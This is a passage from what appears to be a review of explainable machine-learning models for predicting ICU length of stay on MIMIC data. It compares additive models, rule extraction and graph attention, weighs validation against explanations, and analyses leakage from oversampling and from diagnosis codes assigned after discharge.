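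The boosting machine's average error was 3.1 days, compared with 3.0 days for a random forest, another boosted-tree model and a penalised linear regression. With only 183 test patients, the margins of error overlap almost completely. None of the models predicted well, and a linear regression using only age, sex and type of procedure had an error of 3.3 days. Because all the models performed about this poorly, their similar accuracy is weak evidence that making a model readable doesn't reduce its accuracy.

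With yes-or-no outcomes, even exact contributions are easy to misread. *An Explainable AI Approach using Graph Learning* describes a 46-year-old man to whom a boosting machine gave a 34.2% chance of leaving the ICU within seven days. His respiratory diagnosis contributed −0.32, which the paper interprets as making discharge 27.3% less likely. But the contribution is to the logarithm of the odds, so the diagnosis lowered the odds by 27%, not the probability. Without that term, his chance of discharge would have been about 41.7%, or 7.5 percentage points higher.

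Size is another difficulty. That study describes each patient with 295 numbers, including a separate value for every vital sign in every two-hour interval, and a boosting machine may have a curve for each. In their mortality experiments, Zhu and colleagues found the explainable boosting machine about as complex as ordinary boosted trees, with roughly a thousand parts. A clinician can read any one curve, or the largest contributions for one patient, but is unlikely to keep the whole model in mind. Rudin accepts additive models as interpretable but also suggests that people can handle only about seven things at once, a limit that some boosting machines exceed even though they are additive.

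### Ten rules from a thousand trees

In *Extracting Interpretable Models from Tree Ensembles*, Liu, Mazumder and Radchenko aim for a model short enough to read in full. They train a large ensemble, which is a black box, and keep only a few rules from it. A hospital would use only these rules to make predictions, so they don't need to describe the ensemble faithfully.

Every point in a decision tree corresponds to a rule, which consists of the conditions on the path from the top of the tree to that point. A path might read "on a ventilator, and not in the cardiac surgery unit". Stopping higher up the tree gives a shorter rule. The method chooses rules and weights that minimise

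½ Σₖ (yₖ − Σᵢ μᵢwᵢrᵢₖ)² + (1/2γ) Σᵢ wᵢ²

where yₖ is how far patient *k*'s stay was from the average, and rᵢₖ is 1 if the patient meets the conditions of rule *i* and 0 otherwise. μᵢ is the average of y among the training patients who meet them, and wᵢ is the rule's weight. The first part is the squared error. The second part discourages large weights, and γ sets how strongly. The method can keep at most *K* rules, and if it keeps one rule from a tree it can't also keep a longer version of that rule.

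An ensemble of 1,000 trees with three levels of splits has about 10,000 such points, far too many to try every set of ten. Liu and colleagues devised an exact search that took almost an hour on a test problem of about this size. Their approximate method, which improves the choice one tree at a time, took about eight seconds on the same problem.

For their MIMIC-III test, they used 21,023 ICU admissions of patients aged 18 to 65, with 217 features from the first 24 hours. They trained on 70% of the admissions and tested on the rest. In cross-validation on the training data, accuracy levelled off after about ten rules, so they kept ten.

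| Model | R² on test admissions |
|---|---|
| LASSO regression | 0.19 |
| Single decision tree | 0.21 |
| Ten extracted rules | 0.31 |
| Boosted ensemble of 1,000 trees | 0.32 |

The ten rules recover most of the ensemble's advantage over a single tree. This is the best evidence on MIMIC-III for Rudin's position, because it concerns length of stay itself and the whole model fits in a short table:

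| Conditions in the first 24 hours | Days added to the average stay |
|---|---|
| Ventilator; at least 9 kinds of diagnosis code; at least 10 measurements of breath volume | +2.93 |
| Ventilator; not in the cardiac surgery unit; no breathing support by mask | +2.35 |
| Ventilator; at least 17 kinds of diagnosis code; no pressure-support mode | +3.05 |
| Highest plateau pressure in the airways at most 23.35 | −1.82 |
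| Ventilator; no metastatic cancer; average breathing rate above 20.85 a minute | +1.65 |
| Cerebrovascular disease, such as a stroke | +1.65 |
| At least 22 kinds of diagnosis code | +1.86 |
| Highest plateau pressure above 29.05; lowest bicarbonate above 11.5 | +2.11 |
| At most 7 kinds of diagnosis code | −0.85 |
| Breath volumes that vary by more than about 170 ml (standard deviation) | −0.97 |

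A clinician can work out the model's predictions by hand. For example, an invented patient on a ventilator in the medical unit has 18 kinds of diagnosis code, 12 measurements of breath volume and a plateau pressure of 25, and has had no mask support or pressure-support mode. The first three rules apply and, if no others do, add 8.33 days to the average stay. If staff had used pressure-support mode, the third rule would not apply and the prediction would fall by 3.05 days.

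The clinician might still misunderstand the rules, even in a model this short. Four of them involve the ventilator, so no single row gives the ventilator's full contribution. Plateau pressure is a ventilator reading, and the table doesn't show what value the model uses for a patient who breathes unaided. Four rules count diagnosis codes, which Liu and colleagues treat as known at admission although MIMIC-III doesn't record when staff assigned them. Even the researchers seem to have misread the sixth rule. They define its feature as cerebrovascular disease, which affects the blood supply to the brain, but discuss it as a heart condition. The table makes such a mistake easy to spot, which supports Rudin's case.

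The result comes from one random split of one hospital's data, and it leaves out everyone over 65, about half the adults in MIMIC-III. The 3% loss on MIMIC-III is also smaller than usual. Across 25 other datasets, ten extracted rules typically lost about 10% of the original ensemble's R², and 25 rules lost about 5%. The Rashomon argument also implies that a different set of ten rules might predict equally well but explain long stays differently to clinicians. Rudin acknowledges this instability but sees it as an advantage, because experts can choose the version they find easiest to interpret.

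### A graph for each patient

*An Explainable AI Approach using Graph Learning* argues that additive models do too little to account for interactions between features. A boosting machine fits single features first, then uses pairs of features only to fit the remaining error. The paper's model represents each patient as a graph of points (nodes) joined by arrows (edges), and lets every feature influence every other before it makes a prediction.

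The study used each patient's first ICU stay in MIMIC-III and excluded stays shorter than two days, which left 22,243 stays. Patients who died in the ICU remained in the data. The model uses data from the first 48 hours to predict whether a patient will leave within seven days of admission. About 29% of patients stayed longer.

The graph has 47 nodes, one for each type of feature:

- 7 administrative features, such as age, insurance and type of ICU
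- 18 broad groups of diagnosis
- 8 vital signs, each as 24 two-hour averages
- 14 summaries of medication, seven for each day

The model first turns each feature into a list of 64 numbers, hᵢ. For vital signs it uses a recurrent network, which processes the readings in order. It then joins every node to every node, including itself, which makes 47 × 47 = 2,209 edges. For each edge from node *j* to node *i* it computes a score and an attention weight:

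sⱼᵢ = LeakyReLU(a · [Whᵢ ‖ Whⱼ])

αⱼᵢ = exp(sⱼᵢ) / Σₖ exp(sₖᵢ)

The model learns the numbers in W and a during training. The sign ‖ joins two lists end to end, and LeakyReLU leaves positive numbers alone but shrinks negative ones. The second line turns the scores into shares, so the weights on all edges into a node add up to 1. The model then updates each node with a weighted mix of all the nodes, combines the updated nodes into one list for the whole patient, and makes its prediction from that list:

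h′ᵢ = σ(Σⱼ αⱼᵢWhⱼ)

h_G = Σᵢ βᵢh′ᵢ

prediction = MLP(h_G)

Here σ is a simple nonlinear function and MLP is a small neural network. The weights βᵢ, which also add up to 1, set how much each node contributes to the whole. Guo and colleagues use βᵢ as the importance of feature *i*, and the product αⱼᵢβᵢ as the importance of the interaction from *j* to *i*. The 2,209 products add up to 1, so each is a share of the model's total attention.

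For the 46-year-old man, the model assigned 71.8% of the attention to the respiratory diagnosis. His age contributed a quarter of the weight flowing into that node, so the interaction between age and respiratory disease scored 0.25 × 71.8%, or about 18%.

The attention weights are part of the model's calculation, so Guo and colleagues call the model intrinsically explainable. But the weights show much less than the terms of a boosting machine, which add up to the prediction and are each positive or negative. Attention weights always add up to 1, whatever the prediction, and don't show whether a feature made a long stay more or less likely. The direction of the effect depends on the contents of the lists and on the final neural network, which people can't interpret.

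"Interaction" also means something different here. In the additive model, a pair term appears only if two features have a joint effect that their separate curves can't capture. In the graph, a large product means that much of the information passed from one node to another, which could happen even if the two features' effects were purely additive. Rudin's argument for readable models therefore doesn't automatically apply to the graph model. The researchers also tested the explanations and surveyed six ICU physicians, but neither step makes an attention weight a measure of contribution to the prediction.

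### What follows from the tie at 0.824

The researchers compared six models over ten random splits of the data, training on 80% and testing on 20% each time.

| Model | AUROC | Standard deviation across splits |
|---|---|---|
| Graph model | 0.824 | 0.002 |
| Ordinary neural network | 0.824 | 0.004 |
| Explainable boosting machine | 0.824 | 0.006 |
| XGBoost | 0.810 | 0.006 |
| Random forest | 0.803 | 0.007 |
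| Logistic regression | 0.729 | 0.007 |

The published version, *An Explainable Artificial Intelligence Approach Using Graph Learning*, describes the graph model's predictions as state-of-the-art, but on this measure the model only matches the boosting machine. The boosting machine's result matters more for Rudin's argument. By summing curves and a few pairs, it ranked patients as well as a neural network that was free to combine the features in any way. Logistic regression, which gives each input a straight line, scored about 0.095 lower. On this task, then, most of the ranking performance lost by using a readable model came from the restriction to straight lines, and allowing curves recovered it.

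The tie also suggests that complex interactions add little here. The graph model includes all 2,209 edges but has no higher AUROC than the boosting machine. In the boosting machine, the most important pairwise interaction has an average effect of 0.04, compared with 0.57 for the respiratory diagnosis alone. Interactions may still matter medically, but these models could rank patients without many of them.

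These results don't rule out a better black box. Guo and colleagues built the neural network themselves, and a stronger one might score higher. They also left out laboratory results and clinical notes and reduced 178 categories of medication to seven daily summaries. Models of very different complexity tend to score alike when the inputs hold little more information to find. Every model also used billing codes, some of which may reflect later events, and any advantage from this could hide differences between the models. XGBoost scored lower even though boosted trees can represent everything a sum of curves can and more, so tuning may have mattered as much as the type of model.

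The tie also holds only for the seven-day question. The boosting machine was slightly better at predicting discharge within three days, while the graph model was better at predicting the number of days. The average error on that task was more than five days, which the researchers consider too large to be useful.

Models with equal AUROCs can also give the same patient different probabilities. For the 46-year-old man, the boosting machine gave a 34.2% chance of leaving within seven days, the graph model 8.5% and the neural network 4.6%. He stayed longer, so all three were right if their predictions are read as yes or no. But a bed manager with many such patients would expect about one in three to leave within seven days if using the boosting machine, and about one in 22 if using the neural network. AUROC measures only how well a model ranks patients, so it can't be used to decide which of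 these probabilities to plan with.

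## The case for relying on validation instead of explanations

The boosting machine and the neural network in the graph study disagreed widely about the 46-year-old man's chance of leaving intensive care within seven days. To find out which to believe, someone would have to collect the patients to whom each model gave a similar chance and count how many left within seven days. A clinician couldn't learn this from either model's explanation. Some researchers think trust in medical models should rest on checking predictions against outcomes in this way, and that explanations of single predictions add little to these checks and may do harm.

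### Where a model looked, and why

Ghassemi, Oakden-Rayner and Beam (2021) argue for relying on validation instead of explanations in *The false hope of current approaches to explainable artificial intelligence in health care*. They say explanations can help people understand a model in general but can't help them judge a single prediction. An attribution shows which input moved the prediction but not what information in that input the model used, so the clinician has to supply the reason. Cinà, Röber and colleagues (2025) dispute the conclusion in *Why we do need explainable AI for healthcare*, but they describe the worry behind it, which is that clinicians often can't tell whether an explanation makes sense for a particular patient and fall back on unwarranted intuition.

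People also tend to believe explanations that fit what they already expect. Cinà, Fernández-Llaneza and colleagues (2023), in *Fixing confirmation bias in feature attribution methods via semantic match*, imagine a clinician whose software diagnoses metabolic disorders from images. The explanations highlight fat in the liver, and because fatty liver is a known metabolic condition, the clinician assumes the model has learned to recognise it. The highlighting shows only which parts of the image mattered to the diagnosis.

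Most length-of-stay models use named features instead of pixels, which makes their explanations easier to interpret but still leaves room for misreading. One of the ten rules that Liu and colleagues extracted from their tree ensemble adds 2.93 days to the predicted stay for certain ventilated patients with at least 10 measurements of breath volume. A clinician may well read the high count as a sign of severe lung disease, but it could also mean that a nurse charted often. Readable models have this ambiguity too, since the rule is exactly what the model computes.

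If clinicians supply their own reasons to believe a prediction, an explanation can make them more confident in it whether it is right or wrong. The Schwartz Reisman Institute's *Trust and accuracy* describes a 2020 talk in which Ghassemi said that people over-trust AI when they think it can do something they can't, or when they expect it to reduce risk, and that both are common in intensive care. She would keep explanations for auditing models, but thinks doctors at the bedside need to know when a model is likely to be wrong, for instance because its training data included few patients like theirs.

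As a partial remedy, Cinà, Fernández-Llaneza and colleagues propose writing down a hypothesis about the model and then measuring how well the attributions fit it. A team might hypothesize that ventilation adds days to the predicted stay for every patient outside the cardiac surgery unit, then count the exceptions. This tests a belief about the model across many patients, which is the use of explanations that Ghassemi and colleagues already accept.

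### What would count as grounds for trust

A model that does well on patients from the hospital that supplied its training data may fail elsewhere. *Putting explainable AI in context* (Theunissen and Browning, 2022) describes a Google system that detected diabetic eye disease with roughly 90% accuracy on sharp, well-lit images. In real clinics, many images were blurred or dark, the system often couldn't read them, and it became a burden to the nurses. A length-of-stay model faces a similar risk at a hospital with different discharge practices.

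A model must also be well calibrated, meaning that its predicted probabilities match how often patients actually leave within the given time. A good AUROC doesn't guarantee this.

Results also have to hold for different groups of patients. Pulse oximeters, which estimate blood oxygen through the skin, went into wide use after testing in a mostly white community. Theunissen and Browning cite a 2020 study which found that the devices often overestimate oxygen levels in people with darker skin. A length-of-stay model that uses oxygen saturation could inherit that error.

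None of this shows that using a model helps. To find out, a hospital would need to run a prospective trial that gives the forecasts to some units but not others, and compare cancelled operations, readmissions and actual lengths of stay. Because patients in a unit share its beds, the trial would probably have to randomise whole units or time periods, which would make it large and slow.

Monitoring has to continue after the trial. Early in the COVID-19 pandemic, many hospitals adopted an algorithm from Epic, a maker of hospital records software, to predict which patients would deteriorate, although nobody had tested it independently. Theunissen and Browning think this was defensible when doctors knew almost nothing about the disease. They argue that it was no longer reasonable to rely on the algorithm without testing it eight months later, when the virus, the patients and the treatments had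 changed.

All these checks depend on the outcome meaning the same thing everywhere. A review cited in *Explainability in medicine in an era of AI-based clinical decision support systems* (Pierce, Van Biesen and colleagues, 2022) found 44 definitions of acute kidney injury among models that predict it. The meaning of length of stay can vary too, although it looks simpler, because even MIMIC-III and MIMIC-IV count returns to the ICU differently.

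The MIMIC-III models described so far don't meet this demanding standard. Liu and colleagues tested their ten rules on held-out patients from the Boston hospital that supplied the training data, and Guo and colleagues tested their graph model the same way. Someone who doesn't trust these models because of their explanations has no better reason to trust them yet.

### The comparison with drugs

Doctors already use treatments that nobody fully understands. The philosopher Alex John London argued in 2019 that opaque models are no different in kind, and that patients suffer when people value explanations above careful testing. Pierce and colleagues discuss aspirin, which doctors prescribed because it worked reliably, without knowing how, and citrus fruit, which a trial showed prevented scurvy before anyone knew why.

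The comparison with drugs is a stronger argument for testing models in trials than for relying on their measured accuracy. A drug trial measures what happens to patients who take the drug, whereas a model's AUROC on MIMIC-III is calculated from patients whose stays are already over. That makes a high AUROC closer to a promising laboratory result.

Pierce and colleagues quote Véliz and co-authors, who note that aspirin's mechanism is constant over time, while many algorithms change as they take in new data. Even a model that isn't updated can become inaccurate when the hospital changes. Suppose a hospital opens a ward for patients who still need some breathing support, and ventilated patients start leaving the ICU two days sooner. Their first-day records look the same as before, so the model produces the same predictions and attributions, but the predictions are now two days too long. Staff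 would find the problem only by comparing predictions with actual stays. Attributions for the model's *error*, like those Lundberg and colleagues computed for operating rooms, could then help show which patients it affects.

A forecast can change the care that affects length of stay, a problem with no close equivalent in drug trials. If a prediction of ten days prompts staff to book a rehabilitation place early and the patient leaves on day seven, the forecast was useful, but monitoring will record a three-day error.

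Blackman and Veerapen (2025), in *On the practical, ethical, and legal necessity of clinical Artificial Intelligence explainability*, reviewed 34 publications on whether medical AI must be explainable and found no consensus and no trend over time. They respond to the transfer problem by arguing that clinicians can compare their patients with the training population, as they would with the participants in a drug trial, and that a model with sensible-looking explanations can also fail to transfer. Comparing patients seems to work for age or diagnosis, but it helps less with length of stay, because a description of the training patients contains little information about how quickly their hospital found them a ward bed.

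### One patient, hidden faults and reasons

A validation score is an average over many patients, so it can hide large errors for patients like the one a clinician is treating. Suppose a model's average error is 2 days for 950 test patients and 10 days for 50 others on dialysis. The overall average of 2.4 days looks fine. Separate results for dialysis patients would expose the problem, but only if someone thought to calculate them, and no test can cover every combination of illnesses.

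Cinà, Röber and colleagues argue that explanations help here because clinicians can weigh them against other evidence. If the attributions show that a model treated some laboratory results as harmless, a doctor who finds those results worrying has a reason to set the prediction aside. They add that features in hospital records, such as glucose, have clear meanings that pixels lack. This is a good reply to the fatty-liver example, but it depends on the attributions being faithful and on clinicians using them well. Blackman and Veerapen doubt this, citing evidence that inaccurate predictions can mislead clinicians.

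The second reply is that explanations can reveal faults that tests miss. A well-known model learned that pneumonia patients with asthma were *less* likely to die. They died less often because doctors treated them more aggressively. Further tests on patients who received the same care would have confirmed the pattern, yet a hospital that used the predictions to give asthmatic patients less care would have endangered them. Theunissen and Browning doubt that an attribution would have resolved the confusion, because it would correctly have shown asthma as important without showing the aggressive care, which was spread over many features. But an attribution that showed asthma as protective would at least prompt a doctor to ask why, unlike an accuracy score.

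Cinà, Röber and colleagues call the choice between testing and explaining a false dichotomy. They suggest using explanations to discard implausible models before a trial begins, since trials are slow and expensive. Ghassemi also wants explanations used in audits, so the two sides agree more than their papers' titles imply. They still disagree mostly about whether to show clinicians explanations for individual patients.

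Blackman and Veerapen object that requiring explainability can lower accuracy but never raise it. Explainable models are a subset of all models, so the best explainable model can't beat the best model of any kind. This is true of the best possible models, but developers have to find a good model with limited data, and a restriction can help them do that. This may be one reason the boosting machine outscored XGBoost in the graph study.

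The third reply is that patients may be owed reasons however accurate the model is. *Informed consent and bioethical advances in clinical settings* argues that explainability is essential to any medical procedure because consent depends on it. Theunissen and Browning describe a cancer patient whose doctors pressed her to have more chemotherapy because a system predicted that it would lower her risk of recurrence. The doctors couldn't tell her what the prediction was based on, how developers had trained the system or which cancers it handled best.

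Blackman and Veerapen answer that consent has never required knowing how a treatment works, only its risks and benefits. They also argue that clinicians who have other evidence can justify a decision without the model's explanation, and that those who don't couldn't assess the explanation anyway. This second argument leaves out a common case, where a clinician can't make the forecast alone but would notice from the explanation that the model relied on a mistyped blood pressure.

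How much this matters for length of stay depends on how the prediction is used. Hospitals don't owe patients an explanation of next week's staffing forecast, but a patient whose operation is postponed because a model predicts a long stay has a much stronger claim to a reason. A list of SHAP values might be a poor one, since attributions aren't causes.

### What regulators ask for

American rules give explanations a limited role. Guidance from the FDA (2026) describes when software that advises clinicians is not regulated as a medical device. Among other conditions, professionals must be able to independently review the basis for a recommendation, so that they don't rely primarily on the software. Software that doesn't meet every condition can still be used in hospitals, but under FDA oversight.

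Much of the "basis" can be information about validation instead of a list of attributions. According to the law firm Frier Levitt, the FDA recommends stating the intended use, the patient population, the required inputs and, in plain language, how developers built and validated the algorithm.

Intensive care is a hard case under this guidance. Covington's *5 key takeaways from FDA's revised clinical decision support CDS software guidance* (2026) explains that the FDA now considers time pressure when it judges whether independent review is possible. In the agency's example, it would generally not regulate software that predicts a patient's future risk of heart problems, unless the prediction covers the next 24 hours. Software that analyses repeated readings from a monitoring device also remains a medical device, however good its explanations, and that rule could cover some ICU models. A forecast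 that managers use only for staffing probably raises neither issue, because it makes no recommendations about diagnosis or treatment.

European rules appear to be stricter. *The ethical and regulatory framework of medical artificial intelligence*, which concerns diagnosis from images, describes explanations as mandatory in the European Union and only recommended internationally. Blackman and Veerapen found scholars divided over whether the law creates a right to an explanation or merely encourages one. Even Cinà, Röber and colleagues think the techniques may be too immature for regulators to mandate. They would let developers choose a technique but require them to justify the choice.

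Some researchers want both validation and explanations. In their September 2026 editorial, *Explainable artificial intelligence for trustworthy and human-centric healthcare*, Stan, Stiglic and Juarez warn that an accurate prediction may be hard to scrutinise and that a persuasive explanation may be weak evidence that a prediction is dependable.

### Where the disagreement is factual

Better evidence could settle much of this dispute. The case for explaining complex models after training depends on whether they stay more accurate than readable ones once researchers remove information that would not have been available in time, whether attributions describe what the model computed, and whether doctors who find them convincing are doing more than seeing their own expectations. Rudin's case would weaken if readable models lost much accuracy under the same conditions, or if clinicians misread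 them as easily as they misread attributions. Ghassemi and colleagues' case would weaken if clinicians who see explanations catch more of a model's mistakes than clinicians who see only its predictions. Whichever of the three positions they hold, researchers also need to know what happens when developers delete race or insurance from the data, because a model may recover either one from other features, and neither a list of attributions nor an overall accuracy score would necessarily reveal it.

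## How accurate the models are once leaked information is removed

A few published models of ICU length of stay score far higher than the rest, including one with a perfect AUROC on MIMIC-III. Scores like these often result from leakage, meaning that training or testing used information nobody would have when the prediction is needed. Leakage can come from a feature, such as a diagnosis that staff coded after the patient left, or from test patients who are near-copies of patients in the training data. A list of influential features might reveal a leaked diagnosis but almost certainly not near-copied patients.

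### A perfect score on lung cancer patients

*An explainable machine learning framework for lung cancer hospital length of stay* (Alsinglawi, Alshari and colleagues, 2022) describes models that predict whether patients with lung cancer will stay in the ICU for more than seven days. The researchers compared a random forest, XGBoost and logistic regression on MIMIC-III data and chose the random forest. Only about one stay in seven was long, so they tried six ways of balancing long and short stays.

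| Balancing method | What it does | Reported AUROC |
|---|---|---|
| ADASYN | Adds synthetic long-stay patients, mostly where real ones resemble short-stay patients | 100% |
| SMOTE | Adds synthetic long-stay patients | 98% |
| SMOTE with Tomek links | Adds synthetic patients, then removes ambiguous cases | 98% |
| SMOTE with ENN | Adds synthetic patients, then removes more ambiguous cases | 97% |
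| Tomek links alone | Only removes ambiguous cases | 50% |
| ENN alone | Only removes ambiguous cases | 50% |

They concluded that methods which only remove patients are unsuitable for predicting length of stay.

They then used SHAP to explain the random forest. Temperature, emergency admission, glucose and breathing rate were among the highest-ranked features, and the researchers wrote that the ranking had "clinical soundness". They also used the explanations to choose between balancing methods. ADASYN scored better, but they considered the SHAP ranking from the SMOTE version more definitive and more satisfying to clinicians, and they took this as verification that the model was suitable. They acknowledged that the sample was small and that they had not tested the model at another hospital.

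### How synthetic patients got into the test

Ramachandra, Vandewiele and colleagues (2022), in *Perfectly predicting ICU length of stay*, challenged the result, pointing out that the dataset contained only 119 patients, 15 of them with long stays. Without any balancing, the random forest's accuracy was 87.4%, the same as predicting "short" for every patient.

The Ghent researchers inferred the error from the modelling code. Alsinglawi and colleagues appear to have set aside 30% of the patients, balanced the remaining 70%, and then split the balanced data again into training and test sets. The test set therefore contained synthetic patients. The published results support this, because they show 20 long-stay cases in the test set although the whole dataset had only 15.

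SMOTE creates a synthetic patient by choosing a real long-stay patient, *x*, and a similar one, *x′*, and picking a random point between them:

x_new = x + λ(x′ − x), with λ between 0 and 1

Suppose one patient has a temperature of 100°F and a glucose of 140, and the other has 102°F and 180. With λ at 0.25, the synthetic patient has 100.5°F and 150. If the two real patients are in the training set and the synthetic one is in the test set, the model is tested on a point between two cases it was trained on. A random forest can classify that point correctly by memorising its training data, without learning anything that applies to a new patient.

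This would have happened often. If the first split kept the proportions of the dataset, it left about 10 real long-stay patients and 73 short-stay ones. Balancing the two groups takes more than 60 synthetic long-stay patients, so most of the long-stay cases in the test set would have been synthetic. When 70% of cases are randomly assigned to training, there is about a 91% chance that the training set includes at least one of the two patients a synthetic patient was generated from.

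ENN and Tomek links, the two methods that scored 50%, add no synthetic patients, so they were the only ones tested entirely on real patients. The percentages in the paper imply a test set of 19 patients for ENN, including two long stays, and 24 for Tomek links, including one. The model missed all three long stays. The samples are so small that these results are weak evidence about either method, but Alsinglawi and colleagues rejected the only tests that synthetic patients had not contaminated.

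Ramachandra and colleagues rebuilt the dataset to measure the effect of the fault. The original researchers declined to share the code that extracted the features, so the team worked from the published description and found 112 patients, 10 of them with long stays. They divided the patients into ten parts and tested on each part in turn, after training on the other nine. They also varied when they filled in missing values, which can also leak information if the filled-in values draw on test patients.

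| Order of steps | Mean AUROC | Standard deviation across the ten tests |
|---|---|---|
| Fill in values and oversample, then split | 99.90% | 0.30 |
| Split, then fill in values and oversample | 88.91% | 24.97 |
| Split, then fill in values, with no oversampling | 86.73% | 16.57 |

Doing the steps in the wrong order reproduced the near-perfect score. With the correct order, the mean AUROC was 11 percentage points lower and results varied widely between tests. Each test contained one long-stay patient and about ten short-stay patients, so each AUROC was the share of short-stay patients whom the model ranked below the long-stay patient. With that much variation, the difference of about two points between oversampling and not oversampling could easily be chance.

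Ramachandra and colleagues call 88.91% a more believable result, but it is probably still too high for a prediction at admission. Their rebuilt features include each patient's average laboratory results and the drugs given during the stay, much of which is unknown on arrival. Like the original study, their study leaves out patients who died. Ten long stays are too few to show how well a model can predict them.

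SHAP couldn't have exposed the oversampling fault, which was in the choice of test cases. SHAP only describes how the random forest uses inputs such as temperature or glucose, and the forest may have used both sensibly. The explanation made the model look sound and seems to have impressed later researchers. *An Explainable AI Approach using Graph Learning* cites the lung cancer study as a case where SHAP was "particularly useful", without mentioning the Ghent reanalysis in that discussion.

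The article by Alsinglawi and colleagues has 126 citations in Scopus, and its online version still reports the AUROC of 100%. A later paper from the group, *Predicting hospital stay length using explainable machine learning* (2024), reports an AUROC of 98% for XGBoost on data from real hospital stays and describes the resulting models as trustworthy. That score is so far above most results for the same kind of question that readers should check whether the researchers balanced the data before splitting it, though it doesn't prove that they repeated the mistake.

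### Billing codes that hospitals assign after discharge

The second, more common kind of leakage comes from the International Classification of Diseases (ICD) codes that hospitals use to bill for each admission. In MIMIC, staff assign these codes after discharge by reviewing the patient's notes. A patient might arrive with unexplained abdominal pain, turn out to have appendicitis, and then develop septic shock. On the first day, staff would know only about the pain, but a model trained on the final codes gets all three from the start.

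*Diagnostic Codes in AI Prediction Models and Label Leakage* (Ramadan, Liu and colleagues, JAMA Network Open, December 2025) tested how well models could predict in-hospital death from ICD codes alone, without vital signs, laboratory results or drug records. The researchers used 422,534 admissions from MIMIC-IV. They trained the models on the earliest 70% and tested them on the most recent 20%, leaving out test patients who also had admissions in the training data.

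Logistic regression reached an AUROC of 0.976, and the random forest and XGBoost scored almost the same. Ramadan and colleagues note that this result beats those of published models that use many more kinds of input. One of these models is a transformer (the type of neural network behind most language models) that predicts how a patient's record will continue.

Here the explanations did expose the problem. The codes with the highest odds ratios in the logistic regression included cardiac arrest, brain death and palliative care. A doctor can see from the code's name that a model that predicts death from brain death is useless, however accurate it is.

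Other features were harder to interpret, such as a superficial injury to the cornea, the clear front of the eye, which ranked seventeenth in XGBoost. Ramadan and colleagues suggest that doctors record such minor problems when a patient is otherwise stable, so the code may signal a low risk of death. But XGBoost's importance score doesn't show whether a feature raised or lowered the risk. The code could also signal a higher risk, because heavily sedated patients may not fully close their eyes, which can injure the cornea. Even researchers looking for leakage had to supply their own reason for this feature's importance. Ghassemi and colleagues warn that clinicians do the same with explanations.

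Ramadan and colleagues examined how common the practice is by searching for prediction studies that used MIMIC-III or MIMIC-IV, starting with those cited most often per year. Of 92 studies that predicted an outcome within a single admission, 37 used ICD codes from that same admission as inputs, although, according to the documentation of both databases, the codes are produced after discharge. At least three of the 37 predicted length of stay.

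A flag that marks a condition as present on admission does not solve the problem, because coders add it after assigning the code. Ramadan and colleagues recommend using only information already stored in the hospital's system at the time of the prediction. Codes from earlier admissions may be acceptable, because a returning patient's diabetes, for example, would already be on record.

### What the codes may do to length-of-stay models

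Ramadan and colleagues measured how the codes affect predictions of death, so applying their result to length of stay is an inference. The mechanism should be similar, because complications lengthen a stay and a longer stay leaves more time for complications. Zi and colleagues note that long ICU stays are associated with infections caught in hospital, delirium and muscle wasting. If the codes include such a complication, a model can predict a long stay from one of its consequences.

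Suppose two pneumonia patients look identical on the first day. One recovers and leaves on day four. The other's kidneys fail on day six, and that patient stays for two weeks. A model trained on the final diagnosis codes learns that kidney failure adds many days, so it can tell these two patients apart in a retrospective test. On the first day, neither patient has the kidney failure code, so the model would predict the same stay for both. It would probably also underestimate their average stay, because it has learned to associate an absence of complications with a short stay.

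Zi and colleagues write that they took all features from the first 48 hours to avoid leakage. But their MIMIC-IV model includes ICD codes in each patient's fixed description and uses them to link similar patients. A language model also turns the codes' text into a second measure of similarity. The codes could therefore account for some of the model's accuracy, which fell only slightly when the researchers removed physiological measurements. Testing the model without the codes would show how much its accuracy depends on them.

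The graph model in *An Explainable AI Approach using Graph Learning* may have the same problem, since its inputs include groups of diagnoses. For the 46-year-old man, most of the attention weight was on a respiratory diagnosis. The attention weight is the same, and the explanation looks equally plausible, whether that diagnosis was the reason for admission or a pneumonia that developed on day five. But in the second case, the model had information that wasn't yet available at the time of the prediction.

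One of Liu and colleagues' ten rules adds 1.86 days to the predicted stay for patients with at least 22 kinds of diagnosis code. Patients who stay longer have more time to accumulate codes, so this rule may partly measure the length of the stay itself.

The codes also weaken the evidence that the ten rules and the explainable boosting machine are about as accurate as complex models, because every model in those comparisons used them. Without the codes, the gap in accuracy might be larger or smaller. Researchers could find out by rerunning the comparisons with inputs limited to what staff knew at the time of prediction.

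Diagnosis codes probably inflate accuracy less when models predict length of stay than when they predict death, since no code indicates a long stay as clearly as "brain death" indicates a death. In *Improving Hospital Length of Stay Prediction through Heterogeneous Data Integration*, Al Musawi, Rana and colleagues (2025) used diagnosis and procedure codes along with drugs, laboratory tests and other data from MIMIC-III. Their best models for telling short stays from long ones reached an F1 score of only about 0.79. So the codes don't make the problem easy, though the score could be lower without them.

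### An R² of 0.86 from 48 patients

Hasan, Hamdan and colleagues report an R² of 0.86 for XGBoost in *Prediction of Length-of-stay on MIMIC-III Database Using Machine Learning*, compared with 0.32 for the thousand-tree ensemble. Their study, one of the 37 that Ramadan and colleagues identified, used the free demonstration version of MIMIC-III, which covers 100 patients. Only 48 of them had all six features the researchers wanted, and the researchers kept 20% of those, about ten patients, for testing. With so few test patients, R² can change greatly depending on how well the model predicts one unusually long stay.

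The reported errors are also inconsistent with the R² values. The paper reports an R² of 0.86 and a root mean squared error of 1.2 for XGBoost, and 0.52 and 28.8 for the random forest. For models tested on the same patients, mean squared error is proportional to one minus R². The random forest's squared error should therefore be about 3.4 times as large as XGBoost's, but the reported errors make it 576 times as large. Either at least one of these figures is wrong or the models were tested on different data.

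The most important feature was the ICD code, followed by the hourly amount of saline and the rate of drug delivery. The researchers entered the codes as ordinary numbers, although the codes are only labels. In the ICD-9 system, 410 is a heart attack, 486 is pneumonia and 584 is sudden kidney failure. A tree that splits at 500 groups heart attack with pneumonia, and separates both from kidney failure, because of the order of the catalogue rather than any similarity between the two conditions.

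The ranking may also depend on how XGBoost scores features. Its F score, which is unrelated to the F1 score for accuracy, is normally the number of times the trees split on a feature. Features with many different values offer more places to split. The three features that the researchers treated as numbers took the top three places, above the three they treated as categories, but this could have happened even if the numerical features weren't much more informative.

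The paper gives no cut-off time for any of its inputs. If the saline and drug rates are averages over the whole stay, they include information from after a hospital would want the prediction. The explanation ranked a suspicious feature first, but Hasan and colleagues interpreted it as a discovery about what determines length of stay. A reader would have to know how hospitals assign billing codes to see why the feature is suspicious.

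Al Musawi and colleagues later cited the R² of 0.86 in their literature review. They mention that the study had only 100 records, but not that the codes were recorded after discharge. They also say the lung cancer model achieved "notable performance", so someone who relied on the review could take both results as targets to beat.

### When a model may have been given the answer

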